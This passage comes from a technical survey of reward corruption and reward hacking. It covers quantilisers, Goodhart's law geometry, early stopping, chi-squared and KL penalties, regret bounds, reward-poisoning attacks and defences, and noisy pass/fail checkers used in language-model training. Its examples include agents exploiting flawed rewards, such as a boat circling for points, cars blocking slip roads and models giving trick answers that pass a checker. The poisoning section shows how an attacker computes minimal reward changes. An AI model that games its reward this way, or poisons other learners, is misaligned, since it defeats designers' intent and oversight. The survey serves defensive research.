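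Most agents can't get much reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues also define a general version. It groups states into separate sets, each of which supplies a substantial share of some policy's observed reward, and it is more likely to choose policies that get reward from many states. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies wouldn't help if they all got their reward from the same corrupt state. The bound is weak when an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, and the method needs far too much data and computation to be practical in its current form.

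A 2017 experiment tested the simple version of the quantiliser on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goals, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01 after a million steps. Quantilisers had almost the same observed reward and a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77. With a single goal, their true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38, and it was lowest at the threshold that the formula recommends. Most tiles on these grids had a true reward of only 0.1, so the assumption that good states are common did not hold.

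Quantilisation may work better in CoastRunners. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantiliser could choose from many winning policies if it gave up about 20 percent of the score, which is roughly the circling boat's advantage.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two objections to quantilisers. The first is that raising the threshold seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the 100-state example, raising the threshold from 0.86 to 0.95 lifts the pool's average observed reward from 0.93 to 0.975 but lowers its average true reward from 0.864 to 0.81. At a threshold of 1, only the false top state is left, and its true reward is 0.01. The second objection is that a quantiliser has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

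### Why true return can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens to a trained agent. Each policy has a list of visit counts, which can be treated as a point in space. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Return is linear in visit counts, so a reward defines a direction in which return rises steadily.

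The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree, ignoring any part of each reward that adds the same return under every policy. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies the same way. If it is below 90 degrees, a small step in the direction of the observed reward also raises the true return. But the agent eventually reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the observed return but may lower the true return.

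In the three-state example, the polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, the observed rewards are 1, 1.2 and 0, and the agent starts by choosing each state a third of the time. The angle between the rewards is about 32 degrees. The steepest path first moves away from C until the agent chooses A 45 percent of the time and B 55 percent. It then follows the edge to B.

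| Point on the path | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Reaches the edge between A and B | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| Ends at B | 12 | 6 |

The observed return rises less steeply after each turn, so the angle between the path and the observed reward widens. A wider angle leaves more room for the path to lower the true return, which is why the danger grows as optimisation continues.

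In 2023 Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return rose and then fell in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They varied the rewards, the discount factor and the strength of optimisation, and found the pattern in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in practice.

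### When to stop

A designer who knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$ can tell when the next step becomes risky. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the direction of travel and the observed reward. Some true reward within $\theta$ of the observed one falls in that direction exactly when $\phi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when $\cos\phi<\sin\theta$. The agent should therefore stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

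$$\frac{J_{\text{observed}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{observed}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R_{\text{observed}}\rVert,$$

where the last factor is the length of the part of the observed reward that policies can affect. The left side is the observed return gained per unit of distance, so the rule needs no access to the true reward.

Up to that point, the true return cannot have fallen. If the gains shrink along the path, as they do on the steepest path, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path. In the example, the second leg gains observed return at 16 percent of the greatest possible rate. This is below the 54 percent threshold for 32 degrees, so the agent stops at the edge with a true return of 7.8 instead of continuing to a true return of 6.

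The rule can also stop an agent that was about to succeed. With observed rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, going to A is the only optimal policy under both rewards, so containment holds. But the angle is 73 degrees, because the observed reward puts B and C in the wrong order. The agent stops with a true return of 6.25, although full optimisation would have given it 10.

In 2023 tests by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every fall in true return, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the designer's limit on the angle is too low, the agent may do as badly as it would have without the rule.

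### Staying close to a reference policy

Designers usually judge a reward by how it scores behaviour they have seen or can imagine. For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues require a positive correlation $r$ between the corrupted and true rewards under a reference policy, and define reward hacking as ending with less true return than that policy.

In one of their simulations, self-driving cars help to manage motorway traffic. The observed reward is average speed, which correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. An agent that maximises average speed blocks the slip roads, so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so their behaviour provides no evidence about how well average speed reflects journey times when slip roads are blocked.

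Their main theorem limits the damage by measuring how far the agent has moved from the reference policy. Let $\mu$ be the visit counts rescaled to add up to 1, and let returns be averages per step. Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy, and

$$g=\frac{J_{\text{observed}}(\pi)-J_{\text{observed}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{observed}}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

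Then, for any policy that only goes where the reference policy sometimes goes,

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the observed one. The remainder is the misleading part of the observed reward, and it has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ raises the average of this part by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any gain in the observed reward beyond that must come from the true reward.

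In the 100-state example, the bound guarantees that the quantiliser improves on the reference policy, but it gives no such guarantee for the agent that stays in the top state. If the reference policy visits all the states equally often, the correlation is 0.88. Staying in the top state gives a $\chi^2$ of 99, and the bound then allows a loss of up to 0.97 per step compared with the reference policy. The quantiliser spreads its time over 15 states and has a $\chi^2$ of only 5.7. Its guaranteed gain is at least 0.115 per step, and its actual gain is 0.36.

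Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train agents to maximise the observed return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\text{observed}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The usual penalty for language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between action probabilities. The $\chi^2$ penalty compares visit counts instead, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The $\chi^2$ penalty also rises much faster than the Kullback–Leibler divergence when the agent does something the reference policy rarely does.

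In experiments from 2024, they compared the penalties in five settings. The figures below are median true returns, and higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Usual penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
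| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, every agent did better, though in the pandemic simulation the penalty recovered little of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true return. A designer who can't measure it would have to choose the strength some other way.

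The guarantee also does not ensure an improvement over the reference policy. Both sides of the bound are zero for the reference policy, so an agent that maximises the bound should do no worse. But for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy beats the reference policy under both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the same correlation but trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with it. In units of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, the worst possible change in true return is

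$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Subtracting $g^2$ removes the part of the agent's movement that the observed reward accounts for, since the correlation already determines how much that part changes the true reward. This raises the guaranteed gain for the quantiliser above from 0.115 to 0.121.

In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward. Agents trained with the earlier method still visited places where the reference policy never went, because the neural network that estimates how far the agent has moved from that policy had received too little training. Training the network more reduced these visits. The researchers tried several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case return, so $r$ ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge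 that there is no principled way to choose it.

### Low average error can still mean high regret

Developers often learn a reward from human judgements and check its average error on typical answers. Fluri and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error does not guarantee low regret. Optimisation changes which answers the model gives, so errors that were too rare to raise the average can end up affecting most of its answers.

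Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the loss under the usual penalty. Let $\tau$ be the strength of the penalty, $N$ the observed reward minus the true one, and $\pi^*$ the best penalised policy for the true reward. Slightly rearranged, the formula says that training on the observed reward instead of the true one costs

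$$-\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\big(R_{\text{true}},\,e^{N/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{N/\tau}\big]}$$

in true reward. The loss is large when the observed reward overrates bad answers, and dividing by a small $\tau$ magnifies those errors exponentially. Errors that are unrelated to quality under $\pi^*$ cost nothing.

Suppose a language model gives good answers, worth 1, and poor answers, worth 0, about equally often. One answer in a thousand is worthless but contains a trick that earns an observed reward of 2. All other observed rewards are correct. The average error is 0.002 and the correlation between observed and true rewards is 0.99, yet the outcome depends heavily on the penalty.

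| Penalty $\tau$ | True reward after training on the true reward | True reward after training on the observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, so a small enough error guarantees a small loss. But the constant can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. In the last row of the table, its worst-case value is about $2\times10^{18}$, so the bound is useless there.

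The $\chi^2$ bound does better on this example. It is negative for the policy in the last row, so the designer can see that the policy may be worse than the reference. For a policy that always gives good answers, it guarantees a gain of 0.44, compared with an actual gain of 0.50.

### When errors have heavy tails

The usual penalty can also fail if the observed reward is occasionally enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference policy's observed return has such a tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high observed return and an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy.

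When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward with little divergence from the reference policy by producing extreme answers very rarely. Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1 percent adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to 0.001 percent also adds at least 10, but produces a divergence of only about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, the first change would produce a divergence of about 10, and aiming for larger rewards would not reduce it.

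A policy this close to the reference policy behaves almost identically to it, so if the true reward has a light tail, the two policies have almost the same true return, however high the observed return is. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward without improving the true return, but training might not find them, and a bounded reward rules them out. Bounding the reward is a drawback when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades shares. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, weakening the penalty for departing from the starting policy raises the true return without limit.

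In 2024 tests, two open reward models gave rewards broadly consistent with light tails. The tests also included a search for text with unusually high scores. Using the best example 1 percent of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths. The search could not cover all possible text, so a rarer and more extreme example may exist.

Independence is the less plausible condition. Suppose a reward model is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The highest-scoring answers will then mostly be middling ones whose errors raised their scores. Kwa and colleagues think dependence of some kind explains why quality fell under optimisation in earlier experiments, even though the reward models tested appeared to have light tails. The trick answers in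 the previous example also show that quality can fall without heavy tails, since no observed reward there exceeds 2.

The $\chi^2$ penalty discourages the heavy-tailed strategy. In the example above, $\chi^2$ rises from about 100,000 to 100 million as the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003. However, the bound requires both rewards to have finite variance under the reference policy, so it doesn't cover rewards with the heaviest tails.

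### What the designer has to know

| Method | What the designer must know | What happens if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | The greatest share of states that may be corrupt, and that good states are common | Corrupt states may make up much of the pool |
| Early stopping | The largest possible angle between the rewards | The true return may fall as if there were no rule |
| $\chi^2$ penalty or worst-case training | The correlation under a reference policy that is worth staying near | The penalty may be too weak to prevent hacking |
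| Usual penalty on a language model | That large errors are rare enough, and do not favour bad answers | The true return may end no higher than the reference policy's, or lower |

Designers can estimate some of these quantities. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements of the true reward to estimate the angle, and people could score a sample of the reference policy's answers to estimate the correlation. The exact conditions for agreement usually require identifying the best policy, which is much harder.

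But a sample can miss the errors that matter most. In the example with trick answers, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. The observed and true rewards would then match on every sampled answer, the estimated correlation would be 1, and the formula for $\lambda$ would give no penalty.

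## Where the corruption lies and how large it is

An agent can fully optimise the observed reward and still learn a policy that is optimal for the true reward, if the errors are small enough or lie in the right places. Designers limit optimisation because they fear that the best policy for the observed reward will be a bad one, but in these cases they don't need to.

Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that is optimal for the observed reward, and let $\pi^*$ be a truly optimal one. Adding and subtracting the two observed returns splits the regret of $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

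$$\big[J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{observed}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\text{observed}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{observed}}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\text{observed}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher observed return than $\hat\pi$. Any regret must therefore come from observed rewards that are too low where $\pi^*$ goes, or too high where $\hat\pi$ goes. Errors elsewhere matter only by affecting which policy the agent chooses. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018) derives its results from this decomposition, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) likewise bounds regret using the differences between two rewards along the paths of their optimal policies.

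### Errors in one direction

Suppose first that corruption only raises rewards, and that $\hat\pi$ visits no corrupt state. Its observed and true returns are then equal. A one-line derivation shows that it is truly optimal, because for every policy $\pi$

$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)=J_{\text{observed}}(\hat\pi)\ge J_{\text{observed}}(\pi)\ge J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Now suppose that corruption only lowers rewards, and that some truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits no corrupt state. A similar derivation gives

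$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)\ge J_{\text{observed}}(\hat\pi)\ge J_{\text{observed}}(\pi^*)=J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*).$$

This holds for every policy that is optimal for the observed reward, so containment follows.

When corruption raises rewards, the conclusion is weaker because it covers only the policy that stays out of the corrupt states. In the three-state example, the true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the observed rewards are 1, 0.6 and 1. The conclusion covers going to A but not going to C, which has the same observed reward but earns no true reward. But designers can check this condition after training by looking at where the agent goes, while the condition for lowered rewards concerns a truly optimal policy, which they may never see.

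An agent that avoids corrupt states can still choose badly if corruption lowers the observed reward of the optimal state. With observed rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0 for states A, B and C, the agent goes to B, which is not corrupt, but its regret is 4 because corruption has lowered the observed reward of A. The agent can also choose badly when the optimal state is not corrupt, if corruption raises the observed reward of a worse state. With observed rewards of 1, 0.6 and 1.2, A is optimal and not corrupt, but the agent goes to C.

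Programs that mark a language model's answers can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. A strict checker rejects some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, so it only lowers rewards. If it always accepts at least one correct answer to each question, every policy that is optimal for the checker answers correctly. A lenient checker, like the one Moya and colleagues used, only raises rewards, so a model that gives only wrong answers that pass can also be optimal for the checker.

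The boat race meets neither condition. In Everitt and colleagues' model of it, the corruption only raises rewards, so to meet the condition for that case, the policy that maximizes the score would have to avoid the lagoon loop, but it goes straight there. The other condition requires the corruption to lower rewards. If it had only lowered them in the lagoon, it would have done no harm, because a boat can win without going there.

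An agent that maximises its observed reward moves towards states with inflated rewards and away from states with deflated ones. For this reason, *Bounding Goodhart's Law* advises designers who lack better information to set rewards too low rather than too high. For example, a designer who suspects that the reward in the household robot's shower is corrupted could set the observed reward there to 0. This loses no true reward if some truly optimal policy avoids the shower.

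The errors can also go in both directions. By the three-part split, $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the true reward if the observed reward is never too low where $\pi^*$ goes and never too high where $\hat\pi$ goes. For example, observed rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 for A, B and C are too low for B and too high for C, but both policies go to A, where the reward is correct.

Designers who don't know the true optimum can use a familiar policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in its place. Write $O(\pi)$ for the amount by which the observed return of a policy exceeds its true return. Then, for any trained policy $\pi$,

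$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\big[J_{\text{observed}}(\pi)-J_{\text{observed}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]-O(\pi)+O(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

People can estimate both $O$ terms by scoring samples of the two policies' behavior. In CoastRunners, anyone who scored the circling laps at zero would have subtracted the boat's whole score, which is far more than its 20 percent lead over human players.

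*Bounding Goodhart's Law* sketches a training method along these lines. The designers fit a reward to human demonstrations without underrating any of them, train an agent on it, lower the reward for whatever the agent does, and repeat. If the process reaches a reward that does not underrate the demonstrations or overrate the agent's behavior, the agent does at least as well as the human. The post describes the proposal as very flawed and intends it only as an illustration. One difficulty is that people have to supply true rewards for the demonstrations.

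### Errors that are small everywhere

A limit on the size of the errors also limits regret, wherever they lie. Suppose that the observed and true rewards never differ by more than $e$ on any step. The discounted visit counts of a policy add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its two returns differ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Applying this to the outer brackets of the split gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

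With $e=0.01$, the bound is 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 2 at 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both figures are 2 percent of the highest possible return. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* has the same result for average reward per step, where the bound is $2e$. The idea is much older. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) tightens a 1987 result of Bertsekas about agents that act on an estimate of the best return available. Small errors in that estimate can reduce the agent's return by only a bounded amount.

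If the true reward separates good policies clearly from bad ones, small regret becomes zero regret. Let $g$ be the difference in true return between the best policy and the next-best deterministic policy, leaving out any that tie for best. Containment holds if

$$g>\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

To derive this, take any deterministic policy that is optimal for the observed reward. Its regret is below $g$, and no deterministic policy has a regret strictly between 0 and $g$, so its regret is 0. A randomised optimal policy has visit counts that are an average of those of deterministic optimal policies, so its regret is 0 too. (The gap has to be between deterministic policies because a policy that makes a mistake one time in a million falls short of the best by almost nothing.)

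In the three-state example, $g$ is 4, so containment holds for any errors below 0.2. This limit can't be raised, because errors of exactly 0.2 can lower A and raise B until both appear to be worth 0.8.

A longer horizon can make the condition much harder to meet. It doesn't in this example, because A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's on every step, so the gap grows with the horizon. But suppose two policies differ only in that one breaks a vase worth 1 on the first step. The gap is then 1 at any discount factor, while small errors on later steps can add up to more than 1. The error on each step must therefore stay below 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.9, and below 0.005 at 0.99.

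A condition based on the gap between policies can also be stricter than necessary. *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this gap with the action gap, which is the smallest loss from taking one wrong action in any state that an optimal policy visits and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose an agent starts at a fork one time in a thousand, where the wrong turn lowers its return by 1, and otherwise has no choices to make. The gap between policies is 0.001, but the action gap is 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the condition based on the policy gap allows errors of up to 0.00005, while the same condition based on the action gap allows errors of up to 0.05.

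The action gap is enough because the errors can change the best return available after any action by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. They can therefore make a worse action look better only if the two actions' best returns differ by less than twice that amount. Chen and colleagues use the action gap to show that an agent can learn an optimal policy exactly from a partly corrupted dataset if it has enough data and the bias from the corruption is small enough.

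The errors can even change over time. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who watches the agent learn and picks a new error at every step. If every error is smaller in magnitude than half of $(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest action gap in any state, a standard learning algorithm still settles on the truly optimal policy. They suggest that designers choose rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would help only if the errors did not also grow tenfold.

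### Why the policy can jump

Xu explains how the best behaviour can change abruptly while the best return changes smoothly. Suppose the reward changes by at most $e$ on any step, and let $D$ be the largest resulting change in the best return available after any action. The return changes by at most $e$ on the present step and at most $\gamma D$ afterwards, so $D\le e+\gamma D$, which gives $D\le e/(1-\gamma)$.

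No such limit applies to the policy, because a small change to a set of numbers can change which one is largest while barely changing the maximum. The table shows what happens in the three-state example when B's observed reward rises slightly and A and C have their correct rewards.

| Observed reward in B | Best observed return | Optimal policy for the observed reward | Its true return |
|---|---|---|---|
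| 0.99 | 10 | A | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | A, B or any mixture | 6 to 10 |
| 1.01 | 10.1 | B | 6 |

The best observed return rises by 0.1, and the true return of the policy that achieves it falls by 4.

The optimal policy is stable away from ties. Xu proves that if each state has only one best action for every reward near the current one, the policy changes continuously with the reward. With a finite number of actions, it therefore doesn't change at all. At a tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can shrink the set of best actions, but a small enough change cannot add an action that was clearly worse. If an agent chooses evenly among $m$ tied actions, breaking the tie can change a share $(m-1)/m$ of its choices, which is 90 percent when ten actions tie. A bonus for random choice removes this jump but somewhat reduces the reward the agent gets.

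A jump can change the agent's behavior a lot while barely changing its true return. If the observed reward is within $e$ of the true reward everywhere, both the old policy and the new one have a regret of at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. The fall of 4 in the table is possible because B's observed reward is already wrong by about 0.4.

Large errors of this kind are easy to overlook when the observed reward omits something the designers value. If they value sound reasoning but reward only the final answer, the error is as large as the value they place on sound reasoning. It is hard to notice because equally correct answers get the same reward, whether or not the reasoning behind them is sound.

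### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can put errors where they do the most damage. In research on reward poisoning, the attacker chooses a target policy and looks for the reward closest to the true one under which the target beats every other deterministic policy by some margin.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) shows that the attacker only has to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions, that means nine comparisons instead of 511. If the attacker can change only rewards, finding the smallest change is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

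Suppose the agent in the three-state example can choose again among A, B and C at each step. The three returns are still 10, 6 and 0. An attacker wants the agent to choose C, with a margin of 0.1 per step. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of squares, moves the rewards for A, B and C from 1, 0.6 and 0 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that optimizes the corrupted rewards always chooses C and has a regret of 10.

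Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use the attacker's thrift against the attack. An attacker who changes no more than necessary leaves some alternatives exactly the margin below the target, as A and B are here. Let $F^\dagger$ be the visit counts of the target, and let $F^k$ be those of each policy that differs from it in one state and falls short by exactly the margin. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the possible true rewards are those of the form

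$$R_{\text{true}}=R_{\text{observed}}+\sum_k\alpha_k\,(F^k-F^\dagger),\qquad \alpha_k\ge0.$$

In the example, the true rewards could be $0.5+\alpha$, $0.5+\beta$ and $0.6-\alpha-\beta$ for any nonnegative $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The actual values are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

The defence picks the policy with the best worst case over all these rewards. It maximises the observed return among policies $\pi$ for which every $\langle F^k-F^\dagger,F^\pi\rangle$ is at least 0. For such a policy, the added terms can only increase the return, so

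$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\ge J_{\text{observed}}(\pi).$$

Here the defence chooses A, B and C equally often. Its return is 5.3 whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, because they cancel out. Choosing only between A and B would have given a return of 8, but only 5 if the observed rewards were correct.

The guarantee gives a lower bound on the true return but does not make the policy optimal. Banihashem and colleagues also compare the defended agent's regret with that of an agent that follows the target policy. When actions don't affect which states come next, the bound on the defended agent's regret is roughly half the other agent's regret, with adjustments for the margin and for the observed return that the defence gives up. In the example, the bound is 5.2 and the actual regret is 4.7. When actions affect later states, the comparison needs a further condition on the visit counts. If that condition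 fails, the defended policy can be worse than the target policy by any amount, depending on the true reward. In a 2021 simulation with four states, the target policy had a true score of −0.42 per step, the defended policy scored 0.03 and the best policy scored 0.34.

The defence also needs a good upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the agent in the example assumed a margin of at most 0.05, it would take C's lead of 0.1 as genuine and choose C every time. If it assumed too large a margin, it might hedge even when nobody had attacked. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence, because it breaks the exact ties that the agent uses to infer what the attacker did.

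Some environments resist attacks that change rewards only rarely, even when the agent has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which rewards are a linear function of known features. The attacker changes rewards only when the agent deviates from the policy the attacker wants it to learn, which happens less often as the agent learns. The paper proves that this attack works exactly when some linear reward of limited size leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged and makes that policy strictly best. For example, suppose three routes are 1, 2 and 3 kilometres long and the reward for a route must be a linear function of its length. No such reward can make the middle route strictly best. If every state and action has an independent reward, this protection disappears, and the attacker is constrained only by the limit on the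 size of the changes.

Designers who want containment face a harder problem than attackers do. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find the smallest change to a reward that makes every nearly optimal policy acceptable. Even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always works. An attacker has one target policy, but designers may have to search exponentially many acceptable policies for the one that requires the smallest change to the reward. They can avoid the search by settling for any acceptable policy, if they don't mind changing the reward more than necessary.

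### When small errors are a fair assumption

Everitt and colleagues point out that errors are not uniformly small in any of their motivating examples. In the robot's shower the error is 1, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the bound on regret is 20, twice the largest possible regret. The bound depends only on the largest error, so it is equally useless whether the shower is the only corrupt state or one of thousands.

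A reader commenting on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* makes the same objection, using wireheading as the example, and suggests that a low average error is more realistic. But *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a low average error does not guarantee low regret.

The assumption of small errors suits cases where the designers reward the right things by slightly wrong amounts. Rounding every reward to two decimal places produces errors of at most 0.005, and so a regret of at most 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9. Similarly, adding a penalty for long answers that is capped at 0.01 per step introduces an error of at most 0.01 per step. Both limits follow from how the error arises, so they hold even in untested states. A sensor's stated accuracy is a less reliable limit. For example, a thermometer that is accurate to a tenth of a degree in the laboratory will have much larger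 errors if the agent holds a flame to it.

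## Whether the errors are random or systematic

A program that checks a language model's answers can misjudge one answer in five and still leave the best policy unchanged. An agent maximises its expected reward, so if the checker's mistakes are random and independent each time, only their average affects which policy is best. A bound based on the largest single error would be useless here, because each mistake is as large as a pass/fail reward allows.

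### Random errors in a pass/fail reward

Suppose that correct answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. The checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho_+$, the false-positive rate, and rejects correct answers with probability $\rho_-$, the false-negative rate. Both rates are fixed, so the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. The average observed reward is then

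$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{observed}}\mid R_{\text{true}}\big]=\rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,R_{\text{true}}.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, gives this identity as background. The factor in brackets is Youden's index, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Most papers call it $J$, but $J$ already stands for return here, so we use $Y$. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that decides by coin toss.

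If the agent gives one answer to each prompt, the observed return of every policy is $\rho_+$ plus the index $Y$ times its true return. If the index is positive, all policies, including randomised ones, therefore have the same ranking under both rewards. With $\rho_+=0.2$ and $\rho_-=0.1$, the index is 0.7. A policy that is always right then has an observed return of 0.9, one that is right half the time has 0.55, and one that is always wrong has 0.2. An index of zero gives all policies the same observed return, and a negative index reverses the ranking.

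When training penalises departures from a reference policy, random errors can lower final accuracy however long training lasts. Multiplying the reward by $Y$ has the same effect on the best penalised policy as raising the penalty from $\tau$ to $\tau/Y$. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and $\tau=1$, the best penalised policy gives the better answer with probability 0.73 without errors and 0.62 when $Y=0.5$.

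Pass/fail rewards are also an easy case because two points always lie on a straight line. With more reward levels, the average observed reward has to be a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) gives this condition as a case in which an earlier method, by Romoff and colleagues, is safe to use. It is not enough for the average to rise with the true reward. Suppose that in the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0.6 and an even gamble on 1 or 0, the grader reads 1 and 0 correctly but mistakes 0.6 for 0 a third of the time. The safe action averages 0.4 and the gamble 0.5, so the gamble looks better although it is worse.

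### How random errors affect training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a checker's errors only slow learning or also change its outcome. The paper models GRPO, a common method for training language models with pass/fail rewards. In GRPO, the language model gives several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

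Subtracting the average removes $\rho_+$, so the expected difference in score between a correct and a wrong answer is $Y/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong answer and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\,\eta\,\frac{Y}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

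One factor of $p(1-p)$ is there because the model learns by comparing correct answers with wrong ones, so it needs both. The other is there because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when the model's internal scores change.

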